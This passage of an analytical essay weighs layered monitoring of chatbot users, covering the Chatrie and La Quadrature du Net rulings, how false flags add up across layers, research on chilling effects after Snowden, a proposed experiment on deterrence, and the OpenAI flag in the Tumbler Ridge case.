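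Kerr's question about combining different methods is harder for a provider than his question about time. A rule based on duration does not help when the mosaic consists of a single chat, a passport and a risk score. The provider then needs a rule about combining kinds of records, such as requiring a written reason before anyone links an identity file to a conversation.

### The Chatrie ruling

*Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. With no suspect, the police obtained a warrant ordering Google to search its Location History, a service that recorded users' positions about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. Carpenter's phone records had located him about 101 times a day, to within areas of one-eighth to four square miles.

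Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 devices that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. It then provided two hours of movements for nine of them, including movements outside that circle, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. Even before Google revealed any names, the data for three of the nine devices showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that officers had first asked for the fuller data on all 19 devices and narrowed the request only because Google insisted.

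The government argued that two hours were too short to count as a search because they reveal no repeated patterns. This argument used the mosaic theory against the people it was meant to protect. If only the combined information invades privacy, the police may take any piece that is too small to reveal a pattern by itself.

Five justices rejected the argument, and a sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result because he regarded the data as Chatrie's property. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the amendment's protection has never depended on how much the government finds. She also considered a limit in hours unworkable, asking whether an officer limited to six hours could take a whole morning's data, skip half an hour and then request another six hours. Kerr had raised a similar objection to the mosaic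 theory, and Kagan used it to protect even small amounts of data.

The majority's deeper point was that officers who can search a database of everyone's past movements, and who know afterwards which two hours matter, gain a great deal from choosing those two hours. The length of the extract is therefore a poor measure of the officers' power to search.

Alito, who had relied on duration in *Jones*, dissented, arguing that two hours of tracking around a public place reveals far less than the records in *Carpenter*. Gorsuch similarly asked the majority why following someone digitally for two hours invades privacy when an officer may tail the same person for just as long. The best answer is that the database lets police trace where someone went last month, which an officer can't do by tailing them.

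The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. That seems right for phone location records, where courts no longer need to decide how much data adds up to a search. But it seems premature for information that people expose in public, such as number plates recorded by street cameras, because a single observation usually still isn't a search and only an accumulation of them could be.

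An assessor can apply the majority's reasoning to stored chats. A full archive adds to the burden even on days when nobody opens it, because an investigator who has it can pick out the lines that matter most. If a provider says that its staff rarely open stored chats and read only a few lines when they do, that restraint belongs in the score for how often the layer affects people, but it doesn't make the archive itself less intrusive.

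The ruling limits governments, so a chatbot provider may still combine its own records. The majority wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone, and mentioned emails, documents and photographs stored with a company. Chat histories closely resemble these, though the court did not discuss them. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that the justices gave no signal about searches of an entire database for everyone who made a certain query, such as one about a fast-acting poison, and did not address data that the government buys.

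Chatrie may gain nothing from winning in the Supreme Court, which decided only that there had been a search and left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court. *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in October that the appeals court had scheduled a hearing. Even if the warrant is invalid, prosecutors may be able to use the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

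Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change did more to protect users of the service than the judgment will, and it came almost a year earlier.

### Watertight separation in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's top court, has approached aggregation by asking how a company stores its records. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (C-470/21, 2024), the full court considered a French system for warning people who share copyrighted files. Agents for the copyright holders collected IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, from file-sharing networks. A public authority known as Hadopi then obtained the subscribers' names from internet providers.

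The court held on 30 April 2024 that states may require providers to store everyone's IP addresses to fight crime in general, including minor crime. The storage must not allow "precise conclusions to be drawn about the private life" of the people concerned, according to the press release republished in IEU Monitoring's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21* (2024). The Greek copyright body OPI's summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, gives the main condition as a "genuinely watertight separation" of the different categories of data.

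According to a summary posted on mov.im, this requires providers to store IP addresses in a secure system, apart from names and all other data. Any method of linking an address to a name must preserve that separation, and regular inspections must check that it works. The court thus treated the same IP address as a minor matter or a potentially serious one depending on how it was stored.

The court also took repetition into account. For the first two warnings, the authority needed no judge's approval to match a person's name to the files they had shared. Before a third match, it needed approval from a court or an independent body, because by then the files' titles could reveal something about the person's private life. The court set a number of matches after which outside approval is required, which is a simple answer to Kerr's question about when a mosaic is complete.

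eucrim's *Spotlight ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the judgment as a partial departure from the court's strict earlier approach to data retention. The digital rights group that brought the case was much harsher. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) objects that the court has allowed mass, automated access to IP addresses together with people's identities and the content of a communication, for petty purposes and without prior review by a court. That is accurate for the first two matches but leaves out the approval required for the third. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) connects the judgment to a wider data retention law that it expected the European Commission to propose in 2026.

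The judgment concerns storage that a state requires, but a chatbot provider could adopt the same arrangement. It would keep identity records and conversations in separate systems and log each time someone links them. Anthropic already has part of this, because Persona stores the verification images on its own platform.

The separation would be less effective than in the French case, however, because a list of IP addresses contains no names, whereas the teacher's chats contain her name, her address and her landlord's. Even if the provider keeps its staff from looking her up in the identity system, they can still identify her from the conversations. Separation therefore protects someone who asks general questions much better than someone who pastes in letters.

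### How false flags add up

The layers' mistakes also combine. Suppose a provider has one million innocent users and four layers, each of which wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000 people. Suppose too that the layers err independently, so a false flag from one doesn't make a false flag from another more or less likely.

If a flag from any one layer puts an account under suspicion, the chance that an innocent user stays clear of all four is 0.995⁴, or about 98.015%. The remaining 1.985% is about 19,850 people, nearly four times as many as one layer would flag. If all four layers must flag an account, the chance of a false flag is 0.005⁴, less than one in a billion, and the provider would expect to flag almost no innocent users.

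Requiring the layers to agree also lets more offenders through. Suppose we add 1,000 people who are misusing the service, and each layer independently catches half of them.

| Rule for flagging an account | Innocent users flagged | Offenders flagged | Offenders as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, running alone | 5,000 | 500 | 9% |
| Any one of four layers | 19,850 | 938 | 5% |
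| At least two of four | 149 | 688 | 82% |
| All four | Practically none | 63 | Nearly 100% |

The two-layer rule looks excellent here. Compared with acting on any single flag, it catches about a quarter fewer offenders but wrongly acts on over 99% fewer innocent users.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the layers make errors independently, which is probably false for most stacks. Two classifiers that read the same port-scanning script are likely to make the same mistake about it. Account-level analysis may use the classifiers' results as input, and a reviewer may look less charitably at an account that software has already flagged.

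If the errors are fully correlated, all four layers flag the same 5,000 innocent people. The any-layer rule then produces 5,000 false flags instead of 19,850. The rule that all four layers must agree also produces 5,000, so requiring agreement gives innocent people no added protection.

Actual results will usually fall between these two cases. Suppose half of each layer's false flags come from a shared cause, such as a job that involves writing about hacking, and the rest are independent. The any-layer rule then flags about 12,460 innocent people, and the all-layer rule flags about 2,500. Those 2,500 would mostly be security professionals, crime novelists and others whose lawful work resembles misuse, and every additional layer of the same kind would flag them again.

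A provider can check for this. Two independent layers with these error rates would both flag only about 25 of the million innocent users. If a review of flagged accounts suggests that both layers flagged 2,000 innocent users, the layers are making largely the same mistakes, and agreement between them is weak evidence of guilt.

The arithmetic supports requiring more evidence for more serious consequences. One flag may be enough to refuse an answer, since the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Before demanding ID, banning a user or reporting them to the police, the provider should require a second layer that uses a different kind of evidence and produces its result without seeing the first. For the gravest harms, such as help with a biological weapon, missing a quarter of the offenders by requiring two flags may be unacceptable. In those cases, the provider could pause the account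 after one flag while a person reviews it, and wait for more evidence before taking more serious action.

Requiring the two layers to agree also reduces privacy, because the provider has to link their results to check. But it can do this with an account number and a yes-or-no answer from each layer, without adding a passport or a copy of the conversation to the same file.

False flags accumulate over time, just as they do across layers. If each of the four layers wrongly flags 0.5% of users every month, and every error is independent, about 21% of innocent users would be flagged at least once within a year. The true share would be lower, since the same people tend to trigger the same layers repeatedly. But a provider that keeps scores for years, and counts old flags when it assesses a new one, is applying something close to the any-layer rule, even if its written policy requires the layers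 to agree.

### When a precise layer replaces a broad one

Combining layers can also benefit users. The German judges noted that tracking a car may make it unnecessary to record the conversations inside. Suppose a provider looks for stolen card numbers with a broad classifier that scans every chat for signs of fraud and flags 5,000 innocent users. The provider then builds a narrow check that compares long strings of digits with a list of cards that banks have reported stolen. This check flags only 100 innocent users. If it catches the same offenders, the provider can turn off the broad classifier and cut the number of innocent users flagged by 98%.

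The reduction disappears if the provider leaves the classifier running. Some innocent users will set off one layer and some the other, so the total rises to about 5,100.

The narrow check would also miss fraud that involves no card number, such as a fake investment scheme. The provider could keep the classifier only for schemes that the narrow check cannot find. Users benefit from the new layer only to the extent that the old one reads less, stores less or flags fewer people as a result.

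## Whether monitoring deters lawful use, and whether more layers deter more

Monitoring can also burden users whom no layer ever flags. If the chemistry teacher thinks a stranger may read her chats, she may not ask about her antidepressant, and the provider will have no record that she wanted to. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they believe someone is watching.

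American judges have been reluctant to treat chilling effects as a harm. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, recounts that in 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the US Army's data gathering because a "subjective" chill was not enough. In 2013 it dismissed similar fears about the National Security Agency (NSA) as too speculative. Frederick Schauer, whose 1978 article is still the leading legal account of chilling effects, himself thought that its assumptions about human behaviour were probably unprovable.

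### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe a question that someone decided not to ask. Solove, whom Penney quotes, argued that courts that take people's word for it would let anyone claim that surveillance deterred them, but hardly anyone could meet a demand for proof.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying large groups. They can tell whether 20% fewer people read an article about a militant group in June than in May, even if they can't tell whether any one reader avoided it. Traffic may have dropped everywhere that summer, so a good study also tracks similar articles that nobody would be nervous about reading.

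A study must also vary the number or kind of layers to help assess a monitoring stack. Otherwise it may show that people react to monitoring, but not that they react more to four layers than to three.

The harm from deterrence also depends on what people do instead. If the teacher asks her pharmacist about the antidepressant, she loses only some convenience, but she is much worse off if she asks nobody and takes it with another drug that reacts badly with it.

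### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from large internet companies. Millions of people learned about the surveillance at roughly the same time, so researchers could compare what they did online before and after.

Penney matched terrorism keywords from a US Department of Homeland Security document to 48 Wikipedia articles, including those on Hamas and ammonium nitrate, and added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the Snowden leaks than before.

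An average can't separate a sudden fall from a slow decline that was already under way, so Penney also fitted an equation to the monthly totals:

Views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × leaks + β₃ × time since the leaks + error

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden change when the leaks appeared, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. Penney left the Hamas article out of the main version because two conflicts in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to it. Views of the other 47 articles fell immediately by 693,617, or about 24% of the May total. The monthly trend also reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views to a loss of 26,092.

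English Wikipedia's overall views fell about 15% that June, so fear of surveillance can't explain the whole fall. Subtracting the overall decline leaves about 10 percentage points.

Penney also compared the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive with articles on domestic security agencies, a topic that should make readers less nervous. The sensitive articles lost 26% of their views. The security articles lost 19%, but only 7% after Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last. The correction barely changed the result for the sensitive articles, so the gap between the two groups is 7 points without it and 18 points with it. Views of a third group of articles, on infrastructure topics such as bridges and power cuts, hardly changed.

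The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 could also explain some of the June fall, because it probably increased interest in terrorism just before the leaks and that interest may then have faded. It is a less convincing explanation for a decline that continued into the summer of 2014.

A modest effect also fits how people rated the topics for Penney. They rated how likely they were to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online, and the average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

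Google searches for sensitive terms also fell. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. The reported drop varies between versions of the paper. Penney cites 5% for privacy-sensitive terms, while another version reports roughly 10% for terms that raters thought might get someone into trouble with the government.

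Some news coverage greatly overstated this. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Total US searches kept growing, while searches for words that might interest the government fell slightly.

People's reactions also varied with the kind of sensitive topic. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", but users in other countries did. An average over all sensitive topics would hide this, so a provider that wants to know whether its monitoring deters people should count medical questions separately from questions about explosives.

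The surveillance had been running for years before people learned about it in June 2013. Both studies therefore measure the effect of finding out about monitoring, which may be quite different from the effect of adding more monitoring.

### Studies that found little change

Sören Preibusch (2015) reached a much less worrying conclusion in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, finding that interest in privacy rose briefly and then returned to its earlier level or below. He used daily data from May 2013 to January 2014, mostly from the US, on Bing searches, visits to privacy-related pages, browser settings and the use of anonymity software. Visits to pages about privacy rose by 4% in the first week and later fell to as much as 13% below their starting level. The number of people using Tor, which hides a user's location and browsing, rose by at most 10%, and only for a few weeks.

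Preibusch compared this with other news from that summer. In the week after the leaks, the share of Bing users who searched for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. The share searching for Prince George rose by 1.5 points on the day he was born.

These findings conflict with Penney's less than they appear to, because Preibusch measured whether people became more interested in privacy or took steps to protect it, whereas Penney measured whether they avoided certain subjects. Someone who stops reading about militant groups has no need to search for "privacy" or install Tor. The two researchers still disagree about how much the leaks affected ordinary users, and Preibusch's data are good evidence that few people changed their habits in general.

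Surveys show a similar pattern. VOA reported that most Americans in a 2015 Pew Research Center survey seemed not to have changed their internet or phone habits. But Pew found that among people who had heard a lot about the surveillance programmes, 38% said they had changed at least one activity a great deal or somewhat. A small average effect can therefore include a large effect on a minority, though people who say they changed their behaviour may not have done so.

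### Which threats people say would deter them

The best direct comparison of different threats is *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017), which surveyed 1,212 American internet users in March 2014. Respondents said how they would react to several situations, including a legal notice warning them personally about something they had posted and a vaguely worded law against online harassment.

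| Situation | Would be more careful about what they say online | Would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a legal notice | 81% | 75% |
| Government monitoring | 78% | 62% |
| Seeing that a friend received a legal notice | 76% | – |
| A vague law against cyberbullying | 69% | 39% |
| Monitoring by an internet company | 61% | – |

Company monitoring had the weakest effect on speech, although a majority still said it would make them more careful. Penney suggests that people may see a company as pursuing narrow commercial interests. That would be less reassuring if the company also passed chats to the police.

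The personal notice had the strongest effect, which suggests that deterrence may depend more on the kind of layer than on the number of layers. A classifier that silently scans every message resembles general company monitoring. A warning, or a demand for a passport after an unusual question, is closer to the personal notice because the user learns that the provider has singled her out. Adding one such layer might therefore deter her more than adding three silent classifiers.

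All these figures are people's predictions of how they would act in imaginary situations, and people often predict their own behaviour poorly. Respondents also volunteered through an online work platform, so they were not a random sample. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, since the same people answered the same question about each threat. Penney never asked respondents how they would react to two threats at once.

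Younger people reported stronger reactions to government monitoring than older people, and women reported stronger reactions than men to a personal notice. Women also said they would be more careful than men about what they wrote if a company was monitoring them, but men and women did not differ in this way for government monitoring. Income and education made little difference overall. These are all weak tendencies. Penney's measure of association runs from –1 to 1, and its largest value for gender in the three main situations was 0.19.

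People who had followed the NSA news closely also reacted more strongly to monitoring, whether by the government or by a company. A provider that explains its monitoring better may therefore deter more people, at least at first. It should still explain each layer, because people can't decide whether to accept a layer they don't know about.

Only 34% of all respondents said they would challenge a notice they thought was mistaken. Younger people and women, who in some cases also reacted most, were somewhat less likely to do so. If chatbot users behave the same way, a provider that measures errors by counting appeals will underestimate how often its monitoring layers wrongly flag these groups.

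In one result, however, women were more willing than men to share their own work online under the law against cyberbullying. Penney interprets this to mean that protection from abuse encouraged them to take part. Monitoring could similarly make some people use a service more freely, for example if it keeps stalkers off a platform where users talk to each other. This seems less likely for the teacher's private conversation with a chatbot, where no other user can harass her.

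### What chatbot users say and do

Research on chatbots is newer and consists largely of interviews, which can show that self-censorship happens but not how common it is.

Questions about sexual and reproductive health are a good test because they may be personal and, in some places, legally risky. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants worried about government access to their conversations, including those about abortion. Some thought that certain words, or the state they lived in, could get a chat flagged as criminal. Others did not think the topic was especially sensitive. The same layer of monitoring may therefore deter women far more in states that ban abortion than in states that permit it, even though the provider treats both groups the same way.

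People in relationships with AI characters disclose a great deal, so they have a lot to lose. In interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), seven participants worried about how platforms monitored and used their data. Some felt that moderation meant constant surveillance, and one feared being reported for expressing political dissatisfaction. But the most common fear, which eleven participants mentioned, was that other people, especially friends, relatives or colleagues, might see their conversations.

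Who might read a conversation also seems to matter in shared accounts. The participants in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) shared chatbot accounts with other people, and some avoided topics or wrote more formally. They could be more self-conscious with siblings and close friends than with strangers who split the subscription cost with them. The teacher might mind an unknown reviewer at an AI company less than she would mind her head of department.

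In *I, Robot?* (2025), a researcher who used an AI-based speech aid noticed themselves self-censoring more and more during the first two weeks, because the device kept a written record of everything. This is one person's diary, and logged speech feels more intrusive than a logged chat. Still, it suggests that storing what people say can deter them even when nobody is searching the log for misuse or threatening punishment.

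How a provider describes a monitoring layer also affects what users believe about it. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes someone who warned others not to enter private information into Google's Bard, because Bard displayed a notice that human reviewers processed users' conversations. Some users pointed out that ChatGPT showed no similar warning. Candid notices could therefore make one service look more intrusive than a competitor whose staff read just as many conversations.

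Despite such worries, many people tell chatbots a great deal. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reported that a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits when users worry about their privacy. But the finding fits the interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), where almost all participants shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy.

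This is strong evidence against assuming that everyone who expresses concern in a survey will use the service less, but it doesn't prove that monitoring deters nobody. A person may tell a chatbot about her grief and still leave out the one detail that could get her into trouble. Someone with no one else to confide in may keep talking despite feeling uneasy.

None of these studies tests how people react to an identity check. A provider could count how many users give up when it asks for ID, but some of them will be minors or banned users. The count would also miss lawful users who avoid a subject because they expect it to trigger a check.

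### Police referral and the Florida arrest

In September 2026 a woman in Florida was arrested over messages to Claude in which she allegedly threatened to attack a sheriff's office. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) cited the arrest report as saying that Anthropic's safety systems flagged the messages and a person then reviewed them. Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

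Monitoring is meant to deter real threats, so that effect does not count as chilling. But news of an arrest may also deter people with no violent plans, such as someone who wants to describe an angry fantasy about a former boss. In Penney's survey, hearing that a friend had received a legal notice made people almost as careful about what they said as receiving one themselves. A stranger's arrest is less personal than a friend's legal notice, but more frightening than a copyright warning.

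Users can't easily work out their risk of being reported. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27 public documents from six major American AI companies. None of the companies published the specific facts that lead to a police referral or said whether it tells the user afterwards. They also didn't make clear whether their broad clauses on sharing data or their narrower safety notices take precedence. Someone who reads only the broad clauses may avoid far more uses than the company would ever report.

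Cheon and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users' acceptance of sharing chats with third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A police referral usually has to identify the user, and the company is unlikely to ask for consent first. This may most affect people who want to talk about violent or suicidal thoughts they don't intend to act on, and who might benefit from doing so.

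### Fear of punishment or the wish to fit in

Schauer's account of chilling effects is a theory of deterrence, in which people stay silent because the law is uncertain and a mistake could bring a heavy penalty. Solove extended the idea to people's fear of what an organisation might do with their data. On both accounts, people will hold back more as the likely penalty grows.

In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) now thinks this explanation is too narrow. He argues that people who feel watched mainly conform to what they take to be the social norm, especially when unsure what others expect. On this view, surveillance suppresses speech and may also lead people who keep talking to say more conventional things.

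An experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, published in 2016 as *Under Surveillance*, supports this. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq, and used a subtle reminder of government monitoring in the survey to test how it changed their willingness to give an opinion. The reminder made participants who supported or tolerated surveillance more willing to speak when they thought most others agreed with them, and less willing when they thought they were in the minority.

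Supporters of surveillance presumably have little fear of it, so deterrence alone doesn't explain why they conformed. Mic's *Online Surveillance Scares Us From Speaking Out* links the result to the "spiral of silence", a theory from the 1970s that people who believe they hold a minority view keep quiet, which makes the view seem even rarer. But Stoycheff's participants were thinking about a public post, while a chatbot user has no audience of acquaintances whose approval she might want.

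She can still infer a norm from how the service treats her. If the chatbot refuses a question about drug doses, she may conclude that decent people don't ask such things, and word her next question more cautiously. Some participants in the shared-account study polished their prompts so that other users would think well of them.

Under the conformity theory, researchers would need to compare the wording and detail of questions as well as their number. Suppose the teacher still asks about her antidepressant but claims to be asking for a friend and leaves out the dose. A count of questions would show no chilling effect, although the answer she gets may be less useful and perhaps less safe.

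The remedy also depends on why people hold back. A believable promise not to ban anyone for a mistaken flag should restore much of the lost use if people fear punishment, but it will help much less if they feel observed. In that case, the provider may have to offer part of the service without storing anything.

A weakness of Penney's theory is that almost any change in behaviour could count as conforming to some norm. A user who drops an insult from a prompt has conformed, but hardly anyone would call that a harm. An assessor should count a change in wording only if it makes a lawful question harder to answer or leads the user to abandon the question.

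### Four predictions about a fourth layer

The main studies do not show whether a fourth layer deters anyone the first three did not. Penney's Wikipedia study and the Google study compare people before and after they learned about surveillance, and Stoycheff's study compares people who were reminded of it with people who were not. Penney's survey covers several kinds of threat, but only one at a time.

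There are at least four plausible patterns. The table illustrates them with invented figures, assuming that users would ask 100 sensitive but lawful questions if there were no monitoring.

| Prediction | No layers | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: each layer deters as much as the last | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Threshold: people react once there is too much | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
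| Saturation: the first layer does most of the damage | 100 | 84 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
| Unnoticed: people don't know about the layers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A study that compared four layers with none would find the same 20% fall under the first three predictions, even though they lead to very different decisions. If the effect is additive, removing any one layer recovers five of the 20 lost questions. Under the threshold prediction, removing one layer recovers none, but removing two recovers all 20. Under saturation, removing three layers recovers only four, so the provider should concentrate on giving users some part of the service with no monitoring.

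The Snowden studies give some support to the idea that unnoticed layers deter nobody, because the changes they measured followed the publicity, not the start of the surveillance. But if a newspaper reveals four hidden layers in one article, users may react to all of them at once. A hidden layer that deters few people also isn't harmless, since the provider still collects the data and can ban someone by mistake.

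Penney's survey is weakly consistent with saturation. If 61% of people would be more careful because a company is monitoring them, fewer are left for a second layer to affect. The conformity theory also fits saturation quite well, since a person who already feels watched may not care how many systems are watching. But people who are already careful could become more careful still, and Penney's questions would not measure this.

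The table also ignores differences between layers. A second classifier probably changes little for a user who knows about the first. An ID check could change a lot for someone who had relied on a nickname for anonymity, and storage and ID together would then deter more than the sum of their separate effects. An ID check could also reduce deterrence for a security researcher if passing it lets them ask technical questions without constant refusals.

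I think this evidence suggests that adding layers that users don't notice does little more to deter lawful use, but that the effect jumps when the provider visibly singles someone out.

### An experiment that could separate them

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors at once. Here the factors would be four monitoring layers: a content classifier that can block replies, storage of chats that staff may read, an ID check, and account-level analysis. Each layer can be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Researchers would run their own chatbot and randomly assign each participant to one combination for a month. The assigned layers would actually operate, and a short notice above each chat would list them.

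A seventeenth group would have all four layers, but the notice would appear only in the terms of service. If this group behaves like the group with no layers, and participants who see the notice behave differently, then being told about monitoring is what deters people. All participants would agree at the start that any of the layers might apply to them.

The researchers would record several outcomes.

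- Sensitive questions. Software on each participant's own device counts questions about health, law and sex, and sends the researchers only totals.
- Switching. Participants can also use a model that runs on their own computer with no monitoring, so the researchers can see whether they move a question there or drop it.
- Wording. Everyone writes a prompt about the same delicate situations, such as an embarrassing symptom or a dispute with an employer. Raters who don't know which group a prompt came from score it for missing details and invented excuses.
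- Beliefs. Participants answer a question used in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) about who can see what they share with a chatbot. The possible answers range from the company to everyone on the internet.

The belief question matters because people may react to monitoring that doesn't exist or overlook a notice they were shown. The researchers should also record age, gender, state of residence and occupation, so that an average doesn't hide a strong reaction in one group, such as women in states that ban abortion.

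To analyse the results, the researchers would estimate the effect of each layer and each combination. For two layers, storage (S) and ID (I), the equation is:

Questions = a + b × S + c × I + d × S × I

S and I are 1 if the layer is present and 0 if absent. Suppose storage alone removes 5 questions out of 100 and ID alone removes 8, so b = –5 and c = –8. If d = 0, the effects are additive and the two layers together remove 13. If d = 4, the effects overlap and the layers remove only 9, a sign of saturation. If d = –6, they remove 19, which would mean that joining a name to stored chats deters people beyond the separate effects of storage and ID. A threshold would appear as a sudden fall in questions when the number of layers reaches a certain point.

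The experiment would have to be large. Suppose half the participants with three layers of monitoring ask at least one sensitive question during the month, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 45% when they add the fourth. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, they need about 1,560 people per group. Seventeen such groups would require about 26,500 people.

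Making some groups much smaller could save money. The most important comparisons involve the group with no layers, the four groups with three layers, and the two groups with all four. These seven groups need about 10,900 people in total. The other ten could be smaller, but the estimates for one or two layers would then be less precise.

Counting questions is a kind of monitoring, even if the text never leaves the participant's device. Every group would have the counter, so it could not create a false difference between them. But if the first layer of monitoring causes most of the deterrence, the counter might cause much of it before the experiment begins, and the experiment would then underestimate the first layer's effect. The researchers could check by adding a group without the counter and comparing its answers about avoided topics with those of the group that has the counter but no layers.

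Volunteers who agree to possible ID checks are probably less worried about privacy than people who refuse, so the experiment would tend to underestimate deterrence. A month is also too short to reproduce the effects of years of data storage or of reading about an arrest.

A provider could test some of this on its users by introducing a new monitoring layer for randomly chosen accounts a few months before the rest. It would then compare how often the two groups ask about health or legal problems, using only group totals. This would show the effect of adding a layer to those already in place, which is what the provider has to decide whether to do. The provider would have to tell the early group about the layer, since otherwise it would learn only how people behave when they don't know about it.

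## What each layer adds to preventing harm

The last step of the proportionality test weighs lost privacy and deterred questions against the harm that monitoring prevents. For a single layer, the benefit to count is the misuse it catches that the other layers would have missed. A provider can estimate this from its own records.

### Replaying old cases with one layer removed

The provider takes past cases of misuse that its investigators confirmed and identifies which layers caught each one. It then counts the cases that would have gone unnoticed without a given layer. Suppose it has 200 confirmed fraud cases and three layers: two content classifiers, A and B, and account-level analysis.

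| Layers that caught the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 90 |
| Both classifiers and account-level analysis | 50 |
| Account-level analysis only | 30 |
| Classifier A and account-level analysis | 10 |
| Classifier B and account-level analysis | 10 |
| Classifier A only | 6 |
| Classifier B only | 4 |

Classifier A caught 156 cases, classifier B caught 154 and account-level analysis caught 100. Account-level analysis still made the largest marginal contribution, because the provider would have missed 30 cases without it, compared with 6 without classifier A and 4 without classifier B.

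Each classifier adds little while the other is running, but the provider would miss 100 cases if it removed both. Once B is gone, A's marginal contribution rises from 6 cases to 96. The provider should therefore remove one layer at a time and recalculate before removing another.

The replay also has to account for how layers depend on each other. If account-level analysis uses the classifiers' flags as input, it would have caught fewer cases without them, so the provider has to rerun that analysis without the flags instead of just deleting the classifiers' row from the table.

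A harder problem is that the records contain only the misuse that somebody found. The provider can add cases reported by police, victims or journalists, and it can estimate the rest using capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Classifier A caught 60 of the 100 cases that account-level analysis caught. If the two layers work independently, A probably catches about 60% of all fraud, so its 156 cases imply a total of about 260, of which 60 escaped every layer. The true number is higher if both layers tend to catch the same careless offenders.

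Even an exact count of the misuse each layer catches would not measure how much harm it prevents, because a fraudster who loses an account may carry on with another service. The provider should therefore also record what it did after each catch and what happened next. The Tumbler Ridge case shows how much can go wrong after a layer has detected misuse.

### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

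O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the automated systems had flagged the user's conversations several times that month.

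She then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

| Step | What it achieved | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Flagged the first account about eight months before the attack | O'Leary mentions no flag on the second account |
| Staff review | Found that the account broke the rules | Judged that the case did not meet the threshold for a referral |
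| Ban | Closed the first account | Did not keep her off the service |
| Detection of returning users | Nothing, as far as is known | Missed the second account |

Automated detection flagged the first account. In a replay, this would count as a catch, perhaps one that no other layer would have made. But it led only to a ban, which the user got around, so it prevented none of the deaths.

The table leaves out the chatbot's own replies, which may also have mattered. Victims, their families and the province are suing OpenAI in California. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge there described ChatGPT's responses to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the lawsuits. A provider can train a model to respond better in such conversations without storing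 anything or identifying anyone.

### The case for better decisions on existing flags

When OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to tell the police, it had already detected the account, and trained staff had read the conversations. A lower threshold for telling the police would have changed that decision without OpenAI collecting any more data.

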